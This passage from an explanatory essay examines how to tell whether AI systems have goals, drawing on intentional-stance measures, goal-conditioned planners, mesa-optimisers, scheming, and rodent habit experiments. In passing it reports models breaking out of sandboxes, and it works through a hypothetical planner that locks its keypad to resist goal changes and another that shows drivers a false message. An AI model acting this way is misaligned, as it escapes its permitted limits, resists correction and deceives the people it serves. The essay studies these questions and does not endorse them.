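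Their other main objection concerns exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of the same kind, any kind of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A model whose only outcome variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese can't distinguish these goals. MacDermott and colleagues note that it effectively allows three utility functions, which favour getting the cheese, favour not getting it, or are indifferent. Further experiments can narrow the options. If the mouse also runs to a block of yellow wax, for example, it was probably looking for something yellow. But each experiment distinguishes only some of the possible goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard think that definitions precise enough to distinguish all of them would be highly impractical.

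This limits what anyone can learn about a goal, but is a weaker reason to doubt that there is one. "It goes to the cheese" can be a true and useful prediction even if nobody has tested it with mozzarella. The objection has more force when two candidate goals predict the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour in some situation that matters.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a practical problem as well. Put a second mouse in the grid, and each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The first mouse may be anticipating this, and so on. The cost of solving such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They don't think this makes the measures useless, and are open to treating them as one tool among several, but they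 would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations. (They also allow that a measure that corrects for ability could deal with the stone and the black hole.)

### What behaviour leaves open

An observer who knows a system's goal exactly may still be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances, because the observer may not know what the system believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study which decisions an observer can still rule out in new circumstances. They assume that an AI picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, and that this model is correct about the effects of every decision in the circumstances where people have observed the AI.

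In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call treatment 0 and treatment 1. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. Doctors then consider using the AI on patients who also take a second drug, which gives everybody good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the original data but disagree about these new patients. Working through their equations gives the following shares of good outcomes:

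| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model will choose treatment 1 for the original patients. With the second drug, an AI with the first model will stay with treatment 1, and an AI with the second will switch to treatment 0. The two AIs have the same goal and reason flawlessly, but they choose differently because three in five patients didn't have good blood pressure to begin with, and nobody has seen how those patients respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good.

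Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the test compares one treatment's worst case with the other's best case. The patients with good blood pressure, 40% of the total, all did well on treatment 1. The other 60% might all do badly or all do well, so the AI could believe that treatment 1 succeeds for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients. By the same reasoning, the range for treatment 0 is 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of the original patients had already had good blood pressure, each range would be only ten points wide, and a large difference between the treatments would have let the observer rule one out.

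Another of their theorems covers an AI that learns that something has changed but not how. In that case, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have observed.

These results assume that the observer knows the utility function. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that learned a stand-in for the intended objective during training. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to recovery, the AI's preference between the treatments could be anything. If the AI counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, the observer can again set limits on that preference, though wider ones than before. If the AI unexpectedly switches to treatment 0, the observer can't tell from the switch alone whether it has a surprising belief about the drug or wants something other than recovery. Someone who identifies goals with whatever best predicts behaviour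 therefore has to attribute the goal and the beliefs together, and other combinations of goal and beliefs may fit the same data.

This view has a similar difficulty telling means from ends. Suppose the mouse's moves affect whether it eats only through where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse then scores at least as high for wanting to be in certain places as for wanting to eat. This is because we can assign each place the average utility of the eating that follows from being there. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so the new utility function predicts the mouse's behaviour just as well. An observer could tell the two goals apart only by breaking the connection between place and eating, for example by putting the cheese under glass.

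This is useful in practice because an AI aiming at something next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so people don't have to wait a week to find evidence. But it also means that a high score for an outcome doesn't show that the system values that outcome for its own sake. The scores also hold only for the situations that the policy meets. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different parts of the environment.

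### Whether the patterns are real

If the goal we attribute depends on our models and on what we have happened to test, it may seem to be only a convenient fiction. Dennett discusses a similar objection, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians are so intelligent that they can predict everything humans do from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. Would we then have no beliefs or desires from their point of view?

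Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact motion of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone during an order for 500 shares of General Motors and still miss a real pattern. They would miss it if they didn't notice that the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements and words, and the market would have gone on in the same way. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is a matter of fact.

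According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of every element, even if nobody has thought of that description yet. For example, we can always transmit a picture made of 900 black and white dots by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, we can instead send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions, which is much shorter.

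One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. People have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so an arrangement of about ten trillion cells could play chess. Somebody could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand steps, but looking for a good chess move would be far quicker and usually right. Although the rule determines everything that happens on the grid, an observer can still find a chess player there.

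The same standard excludes patterns that people only imagine. Dennett observes that astrologers find elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

So Dennett can grant much of what Rajcic and Søgaard argue. A measure of goal-directedness describes the fit between a model and a system, but whether a model fits is partly a fact about the system. Choosing astrology as a model of the stock market, for example, won't make it predict prices. Once somebody has fixed the utility function, the outcomes and the range of situations, the mouse's score isn't a matter of opinion.

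His reply still allows for more than one right answer, though. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well, and where they disagree, each is sometimes right. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can attribute his own error to noise, just as Brown did when he got her dinner order wrong. Both patterns may be real, and Dennett holds that there need be no deeper fact about which of them describes what Ella really wanted.

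That is a large concession if we care about goals because of what a system might do in one rare and important situation. Two goal attributions can predict behaviour equally well overall but differ in what they predict for that situation, and we can't work out which one to trust from a score averaged over ordinary cases.

The goal that best predicts behaviour may also be to follow instructions, rather than to bring about a fixed outcome in the world. Suppose an experimenter tells the mouse to fetch the cheese on half the trials and to avoid it on the others, and the mouse always obeys. With respect to cheese it scores 0, because it gets the cheese half the time. With respect to a utility function that rewards obedience, it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say that we can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions only if we include the instruction among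 the outcomes. On the predictive view, the mouse has the goal of doing whatever the experimenter says.

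## The view that being able to pursue any goal is not having one

Another description of the obedient mouse is that it is good at both finding and avoiding cheese but wants neither, and the experimenter decides which it will do. On the third view, some very capable AI systems may likewise be good at pursuing every goal they receive without wanting any of them.

Christiano suggested a test when he disputed Soares's argument about long tasks. A system that is good at identifying which action would lead to the most X is asked which action would lead to the most Y. If its answers still lead to X, it seems to have X as a goal. If its answers work as well for Y as they did for X, the system is good at working out what actions lead to, and that skill is enough to explain its earlier answers about X.

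We can run the route planner through this test by writing it as a goal-conditioned policy:

action = the *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × U(*o*, *g*)

Here *h* is what the planner has observed, *g* is the request, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P is the world model, which gives the probability of each outcome on each road. U is the utility of an outcome under the request. The request appears only in U, so a new request doesn't change what the planner knows about the roads. Theorems show that a policy that does well enough on enough different goals must contain a world model.

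Assume that late trips on either road run 20 minutes late on average, and change the request from "on time" to "as late as possible":

| Request | Road A | Road B | Planner picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On time (probability) | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| As late as possible (expected minutes late) | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | B |

A planner that itself wanted punctuality would pick A both times, causing 2 minutes of lateness when it could have caused 6. So good decisions can be evidence that a system lacks a particular goal, if it decides equally well for someone who wants the opposite.

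The two requests must have different best answers. If accidents closed the motorway and made late trips on A 80 minutes late, A's expected lateness would be 8 minutes, and A would be the best answer to both requests. The device that stores only "take A" would then pass the test.

### What the test can miss

A system that serves Y as well as X doesn't want X very much, but it may still want something else. One commenter on Soares's post said they could think of plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. Another replied that this person would still be pursuing a goal, such as answering the question, and probably had further reasons for answering. Similarly, a building contractor's willingness to build either a church or a casino doesn't show that the contractor wants nothing.

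A weak goal can also be hard to detect in a system that makes very good decisions. Suppose the planner slightly prefers routes that pass a certain café, and adds a bonus of 0.05 to them on a scale where arriving on time is worth 1. The road it picks is at most 0.05 worse for the request than the best road, since otherwise the best road would have had the higher total. If the café is on road B, the planner still sends a driver in a hurry down road A, which is ahead by 0.2. The café would affect its choice only between roads within five percentage points of each other.

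A tester who measured decision quality on these requests would rate the planner almost perfect, even though none of the requests mentioned a café. This hardly matters when the choice is between two roads, but it could matter a lot for a system that chooses among millions of plans, because many of them may serve the request about equally well and differ greatly in other ways.

### Design objectives and six abilities

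Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective from its own goals, which helps explain how a system could have the skill without the goal. Insects help run complex societies without needing to understand them, because evolution gave them the right instincts. Ngo thinks the same is probably true of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*. Even a trading program selected for accumulating power could succeed without understanding how its trades affect anyone.

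Ngo isn't satisfied with utility functions as an account of goals, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. Dennett's intentional stance seems to Ngo to work mainly because we already know what goals people, animals and familiar machines are likely to have. How far we can extend those expectations to a neural network with a trillion parameters is what a theory of agency should tell us. Ngo also complains that neither approach allows for a system that tries to achieve something and does it badly. (The measure that MacDermott and colleagues later built on the intentional stance does allow for mistakes.)

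Ngo therefore looks at how a system thinks, and lists six abilities that make up goal-directed agency:

| Ability | What it involves | What might lack it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that knows a great deal about the world but doesn't include itself |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answerer that only considers which subproblem to solve next |
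| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps a promise whatever the result |
| Scale | Sensitivity to effects that are far away or a long time off | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person whose impulses conflict with their considered judgement |
| Flexibility | Adapting plans when circumstances change | A system that carries out other systems' plans but can't rethink them |

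Each ability comes in degrees, and Ngo doesn't claim the list is complete. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes people around congestion.

The list describes what a system needs in order to pursue a large goal in the way a person might, but it doesn't explain where the goal comes from. The head of logistics at a large company could have all six abilities and still switch targets whenever the board announced a new one. Ngo makes the related point that an AI with a high degree of agency might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans.

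Ngo suspects that intelligence would not automatically bring these abilities with it, and compares a purely question-answering AI to the human visual system, which does very useful work without being very goal-directed. Understanding the world and changing it may seem closely linked to us only because evolution selected our ancestors for acting. But humans became intelligent by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment, and AIs trained in such environments will do better if they plan far ahead. Ngo also expects economic pressure towards agency. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that labs are already trying to make AIs agentic because their users want it. So Ngo's argument gives more support to the claim that intelligence without agency is possible than to any forecast that labs will stop there.

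### Signs of an own goal

A system's own goal should become visible when people change the instruction, withhold it or try to replace the goal altogether.

A system's own goal persists when people change its instructions. This is Christiano's test in reverse. The café planner shows this persistence weakly, because its preference for the café affects its answers whether the driver wants a fast, cheap or scenic route. We have to vary the requests widely to detect such a goal, since a target that appears under every request might just be something needed to fulfil all of them.

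A system with its own goal may pursue it without being asked. Boudry (2026), in *What Does AI Want?*, relies heavily on this sign of having a goal. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are drives that persist across contexts, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of programmed systems. If nobody asks today's AI systems anything, he writes, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time".

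Idleness without a command is weak evidence that a program has no goal. A program can't pursue anything when it isn't running, so its idleness tells us little about what it would pursue while running. Starting without a command is also weak evidence of a goal, since a robot vacuum cleaner can start every morning on a timer that its owner set.

It also matters whether a system chooses an unrequested *means* or an unrequested *end*. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A reader of Boudry objects with a more serious case, in which OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody asked for either break-out, and both are good reasons to doubt that such models are passive tools. But both happened while the models were working on tasks people had set. To show that the models had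 goals of their own, we would also need evidence that they were pursuing something the task didn't call for.

A system that judges a replacement goal by its present one will usually rate the change as a loss, so it may resist people's attempts to make it. This is a standard example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals, which is associated with Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

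A given goal can produce this behaviour too. Suppose a driver asks the planner to maximise the number of punctual arrivals over the next ten trips, and the planner predicts that after one trip the driver will start asking for the cheapest road, which is B. The expected number of punctual arrivals is 0.9 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.2 if the planner allows the change, and 10 × 0.9 = 9 if it locks the keypad. The planner has a reason to protect the goal even though the driver supplied it. If each request covered only the current trip, locking the keypad would gain nothing. A given goal can therefore become very like a goal of the system's own if it covers a long period and the system can control its own instructions.

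A good decision-maker need not show any of these signs if people score each decision by the current request. It will score worse if it keeps pursuing an old target. It can do nothing between requests without lowering its score, and it has no reason to resist a new request, because its later decisions will be scored by that request instead. The exception is when decisions are scored against one fixed objective for a long time and people may interfere. By that standard, the planner that locks the keypad makes better decisions than the one that doesn't.

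### Why these signs might be absent by default

Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, argues that the way AI systems are usually made gives no general reason to expect them to have organism-like drives. Evolution selects whole organisms, which must stay alive for their other traits to persist. Machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures by how well they perform on tasks, and the system's survival isn't part of the training objective. Developers can update an AI from outside, copy it, or run it only when they need it.

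Drexler calls the result *responsive agency*: a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. Training a system to win a game, for example, doesn't train it to want to play. He adds that instrumental convergence assumes a system that acts on final goals. A system that can reason about such goals but doesn't act on them has no reason of its own to defend them.

Drexler also claims that the burden of proof is unequal. People who infer danger from capability alone need a claim that holds for *all* sufficiently capable AIs, while he only needs *some* capable designs to remain steerable. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks skill logically requires having a goal of one's own. But it doesn't show which designs companies will choose, and he accepts that AIs can acquire goal-directed behaviour from reinforcement learning or from imitating the people in their training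 data.

One of his supporting claims, that a system can be highly intelligent without autonomous goals, needs more argument. He infers it from the claim that intelligence and goals are independent dimensions, for which he cites Bostrom. But Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is a claim about *which* goal an intelligent agent has. The possibility of an intelligent system with no final goal at all needs separate support, for example from Drexler's argument about selection.

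### Where the system ends

The main reply to the third view is that a planner without goals soon becomes part of a loop that wants things by Soares's definition, like the loop around Christiano's language model. For example, a delivery company might write a small program that queries the planner every minute for the road that would get a van to the depot on time, and sends the answer to the van.

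One commenter under Soares's post, who was trying to state the other side's view fairly, adds that people will have reasons to let such a loop remove more and more obstacles for itself. It could end up with dangerous power even though nobody had ever trained a network with goals about the world. (The commenter personally expects strong forces against this.)

Whether the larger system's goal is its own depends on how we classify the line of code "to the depot, on time", which could count as an instruction to the loop or as part of it. If the line is an instruction, the loop is just a bigger goal-conditioned system, and a manager can test this by editing the line. If the line is part of the loop, the loop has its own goal until the manager edits the line. Both descriptions predict exactly the same movements of the van, so the choice between them seems to be mostly a matter of convention.

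When the manager edits the line, either the van goes somewhere else or something in the loop prevents it. This is a factual difference, so defence against replacement is the most useful sign when the boundary is unclear. Another participant in the discussion prefers to say that the loop wants things, and then ask separately whether people can see and control what it wants. Christiano objects to people who skip the second question and assume that anything meeting Soares's definition will undermine its owners' tests. The delivery loop meets the definition but doesn't support that assumption.

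Training can move the goal from the line of code into the planner. Suppose the company requests only punctuality during training and rewards the planner whenever a van arrives on time. A planner that reads the request and one that ignores it and always aims for punctuality will earn the same reward, so training won't favor the first. If half the training requests were for lateness, the planner that ignored them would produce 2 minutes of lateness instead of 6 on each of those, and would earn less reward. Varying the requests therefore builds Christiano's test into the training. It can't rule out a goal that earns reward under all of the requests, such as pleasing whoever gives the rewards.

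### Advice as an action

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the critique. Both kinds of program calculate which action would maximise some parameter, but a tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. He thinks that saying a tool wants something is a category error, and that a tool has no reason to trick anyone.

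Holden Karnofsky's sketch of the code for a tool AI, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, builds its utility function from the user's input. The tool is therefore a goal-conditioned planner that displays its results. Yudkowsky replied that a tool and an agent would look much more alike inside than outside, since both have to predict the world and search for good plans.

He also doubted that displaying the result is a harmless last step. Suppose that 30% of drivers who see an honest comparison take road B anyway, because it is prettier. An honest display then gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 84% of drivers there on time, while a false message that B is closed gets 90% there on time. If the planner chooses its words by their effect on punctuality, it will display the false message, even though all it can do is display text. Karnofsky's tool avoids this by scoring the roads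 first and then reporting the result, so the effect of the report never enters the calculation. This works well for two roads, but a plan may be too complicated for people to check, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly makes a protein that cures cancer. Somebody then has to decide how the system chooses among possible explanations, and Yudkowsky thinks that if it chooses them by their predicted effect on the user's beliefs, it is again optimising its effect on the user.

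Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, questions the boundary between tools and agents by looking at how people use tools. People ask for directions in order to drive, so drivers who follow Google Maps become "appendages" of the system. He also argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly because people slow things down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. These are good reasons to expect that people will let planners act directly, but a planner doesn't acquire a goal of its own just because its plans are carried out automatically.

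Not every larger system steers towards something, either. Gwern mentions *Braess's paradox*, in which the best route for each driver makes everyone slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute per hundred drivers. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Now the city opens an instant shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow roads. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still faster than a wide one, so the planner sends everyone down both. Each trip now takes 80 minutes. The planner and its drivers reliably produce longer trips, but none of them is aiming for this, and the system as a whole does nothing to get round obstacles to longer trips. We need evidence of steering at the level of the larger system too before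 we can say that it pursues an outcome.

A system can also be dangerous without having a goal of its own. A speaker in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* says that the problem is how hard it is to search for powerful plans that don't kill everyone, and that people wrongly attribute it to the AI that decides and acts. An oracle that only prints its plans therefore has the same problem. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool can find may be to use the AI itself as an agent, because the AI is its owner's most effective resource. Neither argument requires the planner to want anything. Both are closer to the case of the dirt-carrying robot, where a search found something that scored well but that nobody intended.

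### Whether a network keeps its goal separate

The formula for the planner has one term for what the world is like and another for what the request favours, so we can replace the second without changing the first. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith doubts that neural networks divide so neatly. He observes that people who talk about an AI's goals tend to imagine a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which contains the world model, the reasoning and the other skills. Changing what is in the slot would smoothly redirect the engine. He calls this *clean* goal-directedness. In the *messy* kind, the behaviour emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities.

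Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in between. People can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task the first time it is described to them, so they must have some kind of reasoning engine that they can apply to new goals. He expects an AI that matches people on diverse tasks to have one too. But people may also act without deciding to, as when someone grabs a cookie while walking past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons about every trade, although the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency trading. Training for speed on a limited range of tasks favours instincts like these, and every real system has limited time and experience.

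A messy AI's values may affect how well it can do a job it doesn't care about. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a factory farm job. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys working efficiently. Bob tries his best, but he handles the animals more gently and is distracted by horror, so Fred probably does the job better. Christiano's test would detect some of this effect, because a messy system with its own goal might serve X a little better than Y even when trying to serve both. A clean system could hide its goal more easily. Carlsmith suggests that an AI that behaved well in training only to gain power later might need to be cleaner than an honest assistant, because it would have to override its good habits when it calculated that it should stop behaving well.

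Messiness also makes a failed test harder to interpret. Suppose a network has answered a million requests for punctuality and a hundred for lateness, and it sends a driver who wants to be late down the motorway. It may have punctuality as a goal, or just a strong habit of recommending motorways. To find out which, we could close the motorway and ask for lateness again. If the network then finds the fastest remaining road, something in it still aims at punctuality. If it recommends the closed motorway, it probably has only the habit. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AIs to remain partly like this, so for many real systems the answer may vary by request.

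## The view that a goal is a working part inside the system

On the fourth view, a system has a goal when something inside it represents an outcome and how much that outcome is worth, and this representation drives the system's choices. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, define a goal in nearly this way, as the internal representation of an outcome that an animal currently has as its target because of the outcome's value. A rat that presses a lever out of habit can look exactly like one that presses it to get food, so any difference between them must lie in what produces the pressing. Psychologists have run experiments to tell the two apart since the early 1980s. Closing the motorway is a similar test of whether a network recommends it from habit or because it gets people there on time.

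On this view, a system can decide well without having a goal, or have a goal and still decide badly. A look-up table that plays perfect tic-tac-toe has no goal, because it stores moves and doesn't represent winning. A route planner with a badly out-of-date map does have a goal, even if every route it gives is wrong.

### Purposes and goals

The best-known version of this view in AI comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and two systems can behave identically even if only one of them is an optimiser.

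Their example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it runs no search and stores no objective. Its designer did the searching, by looking through possible objects for one that would hold water in. In their terms, the cap has a purpose but no goal. The route-planning device that stores only "take A" is also a non-optimiser, since the engineer who timed the trips did all the optimising. Training adjusts an image classifier's parameters until it makes few errors, but most finished classifiers don't optimise anything.

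Training could also produce a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, and the objective it uses in its search a *mesa-objective*. They distinguish this from its *behavioural objective*, the one an observer would infer from its behaviour. Everything has a behavioural objective, though the bottle cap's is only to do whatever it already does.

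Suppose a program learns to find its way to doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training behaviour equally well, so an observer who has seen only those mazes has no basis for choosing between them. But if the program finds its routes by scoring them with a stored rule, the rule already favours one or the other. Someone who could read the rule would know what the program will do in a maze with blue doors and red objects. So identifying the goal with the rule has an advantage over identifying it with whatever best predicts behaviour, at least for systems that contain such a rule.

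The definition covers some systems that many people would hesitate to include. Stockfish is an optimiser because it searches through moves and scores positions, although its objective concerns only the board. A planner that is told "get me there on time" and then scores both roads by punctuality is also an optimiser. The driver supplied the objective, but it is inside the planner for the length of the trip. So we can't tell from an explicit objective whether it is the system's own goal or one it was given. Someone who holds the third view could accept the definition and still ask what goal, if any, remains in the planner after the trip.

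This definition also leaves out some systems that seem to steer towards particular outcomes. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go without any programmed search, has no goal unless training happened to build a search inside it. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their real worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure for such objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

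### How psychologists separate goals from habits

Psychologists require less than a search to call an action goal-directed. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes such an action as one that combines information about what the action causes and what that outcome is currently worth. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because the response has been rewarded there before. A rat can press a lever just as fast out of habit or toward a goal, so experimenters tell the two apart by changing what the lever does or what the outcome is worth and seeing whether the pressing changes.

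The devaluation test changes the worth of the outcome. *Predictive representations* (2024) cites work by Adams and Dickinson from 1981 as a source of the idea that the brain has both a goal-directed system and a habitual one. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe how an early experiment by Adams worked:

1. Animals learn to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter pairs the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the animals come to dislike it.
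3. The animals return to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

The last step matters because an animal that received the food again could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without food, it can hold back from pressing at the start of the test only by combining what it already knew about the lever with what it has since learned about the food.

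Once the animals no longer wanted the food, those that had trained only until they could do the task pressed less, while those that had trained long past that point kept working for it. Habits also form sooner when a reward becomes available only after a varying length of time, because pressing is then less closely tied to reward.

A second test leaves the outcome as good as ever and changes what causes it. We can measure how much an action matters by

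ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar and the other for food pellets. They then delivered one of the rewards for free, at a rate that made it equally likely whether or not the rat performed the action. This reduced ΔP for that action to zero. Griffiths and colleagues report that the rats performed that action less, and that the drop was specific to it. Tiredness or a full stomach would probably have reduced both actions.

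Balleine and Dickinson used the same pair of actions in a devaluation test. They let rats eat as much as they wanted of one of the two foods, then offered them the lever and the chain with no rewards. The rats clearly preferred the action that had earned the other food. Both actions had been rewarded in training, so the rats must have known which action went with which food.

Rats with lesions in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region near the base of the forebrain, no longer adjust properly when an outcome loses its value, but they still adjust when their action stops making a difference. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites the reverse pattern in rats with damage to parts of the hippocampus. Knowing what an action does and letting the value of the result guide the action therefore seem to depend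 on partly separate brain mechanisms. We should expect this separation if parts inside the animal produce goal-directed action, and it would be hard to discover by watching healthy rats press levers.

### Mice that had the knowledge but did not use it

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on mice with their heads held still, so that researchers could later record from the same neurons for days. Two groups of mice learned to press a lever for drops of a chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. They had the same initial training and learned about equally well. One group then spent two days on a schedule where presses produced a drop at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds, and the other spent seven.

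For the devaluation test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to one of the flavours, then ten minutes with the lever, which gave no rewards. On one day it drank the flavour it had been working for, and on another day the alternative. The mice with two days of training pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. The mice with seven days of training showed no detectable difference in pressing between the two flavours.

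The second test was harsher than Balleine and Dickinson's. A drink now arrived every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the 20-second wait, so a mouse that pressed every ten seconds would get nothing. The overtrained mice kept pressing at high rates and received fewer drinks than the others, and they were still pressing a day later.

Manusky and colleagues then trained more mice and temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habits. Overtrained mice with this region silenced behaved like mice with little training in both tests. They pressed less for the flavour they had just drunk, and they learned not to press the lever when pressing delayed the drink.

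No drink arrived during the ten-minute devaluation test, so these mice couldn't have relearned then which flavour came from the lever. The knowledge must have survived all seven days of training, even though it no longer affected what the untreated mice did. On the fourth view, then, a representation of an outcome inside a system is a goal only if it controls the system's behaviour, and in the overtrained mice something else controlled it.

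### A planner and a list of stored values

The same contrast is easy to build in software. Suppose a machine can press left, which produces food 90% of the time, or right, which produces water 50% of the time. Food and water are each worth 1.

The first system, a planner, stores the two probabilities and the two worths separately and multiplies them whenever it has to choose. The second system stores only one number for each action, the average reward that followed it in the past. After enough training, both have 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right. Both press left every time and earn 0.9 per press, the best possible result. They therefore make equally good decisions and score the same on any measure that uses only their choices.

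Now the food becomes worthless, and both systems find this out by eating some away from the levers:

| | Planner | Stored values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | left 0.9 × 1 = 0.9; right 0.5 × 1 = 0.5; presses left | left 0.9; right 0.5; presses left |
| Just after | left 0.9 × 0 = 0; right 0.5 × 1 = 0.5; presses right | left 0.9; right 0.5; presses left |
| After six more presses of left | (already pressing right) | left 0.48; right 0.5; presses right |

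The planner changes its choice on the first press. The other system can't, because its 0.9 doesn't record that the reward came from food, so it has to keep pressing left and receiving no reward until the value for left drops. If it moves each stored value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, the value for left is multiplied by 0.9 at every press and takes six presses to fall below 0.5. If it moves only a hundredth of the way, which would make it steadier when rewards vary a lot by chance, it needs 59 presses.

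Researchers call the first method *model-based* and the second *model-free*, and many use them as mathematical accounts of goal-directed action and habit, respectively. Engineers sometimes want both methods. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) takes this division from animal psychology and applies it to an artificial agent that has to react quickly and plan over long distances.

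But a system can pass the devaluation test without planning ahead. Suppose pressing left opens a door with food behind it. A planner stores "left opens the door" and "behind the door there is food", and combines them when it chooses. Another system could store only the summary "left is followed by food 90% of the time", called a *successor representation*, along with the current worth of food. If the food becomes worthless, both systems switch at once. If an experimenter instead removes the food and shows each system the empty room without letting it press anything, the planner works out that left is now useless, while the simplest version of the other system keeps pressing left because its summary hasn't changed. As *Predictive representations* points out, the early devaluation experiments changed only rewards, so either method could explain the results.

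This matters more for Hubinger and colleagues' version of the fourth view than for the view in general. The summary system represents food and its worth, and these representations affect what it does, but it doesn't do much searching. So if a goal has to be something a system searches with, passing a devaluation test is rather weak evidence that the system has one.

### Acting differently if actions had different effects

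Following the logic of these experiments, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent be defined as a system that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects. A rock that exactly fits a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

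They illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. There is also ice, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter can change where the cheese usually is, or change the ice:

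| | Mouse tries to go right | Mouse tries to go left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original set-up | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 30% | 70% |

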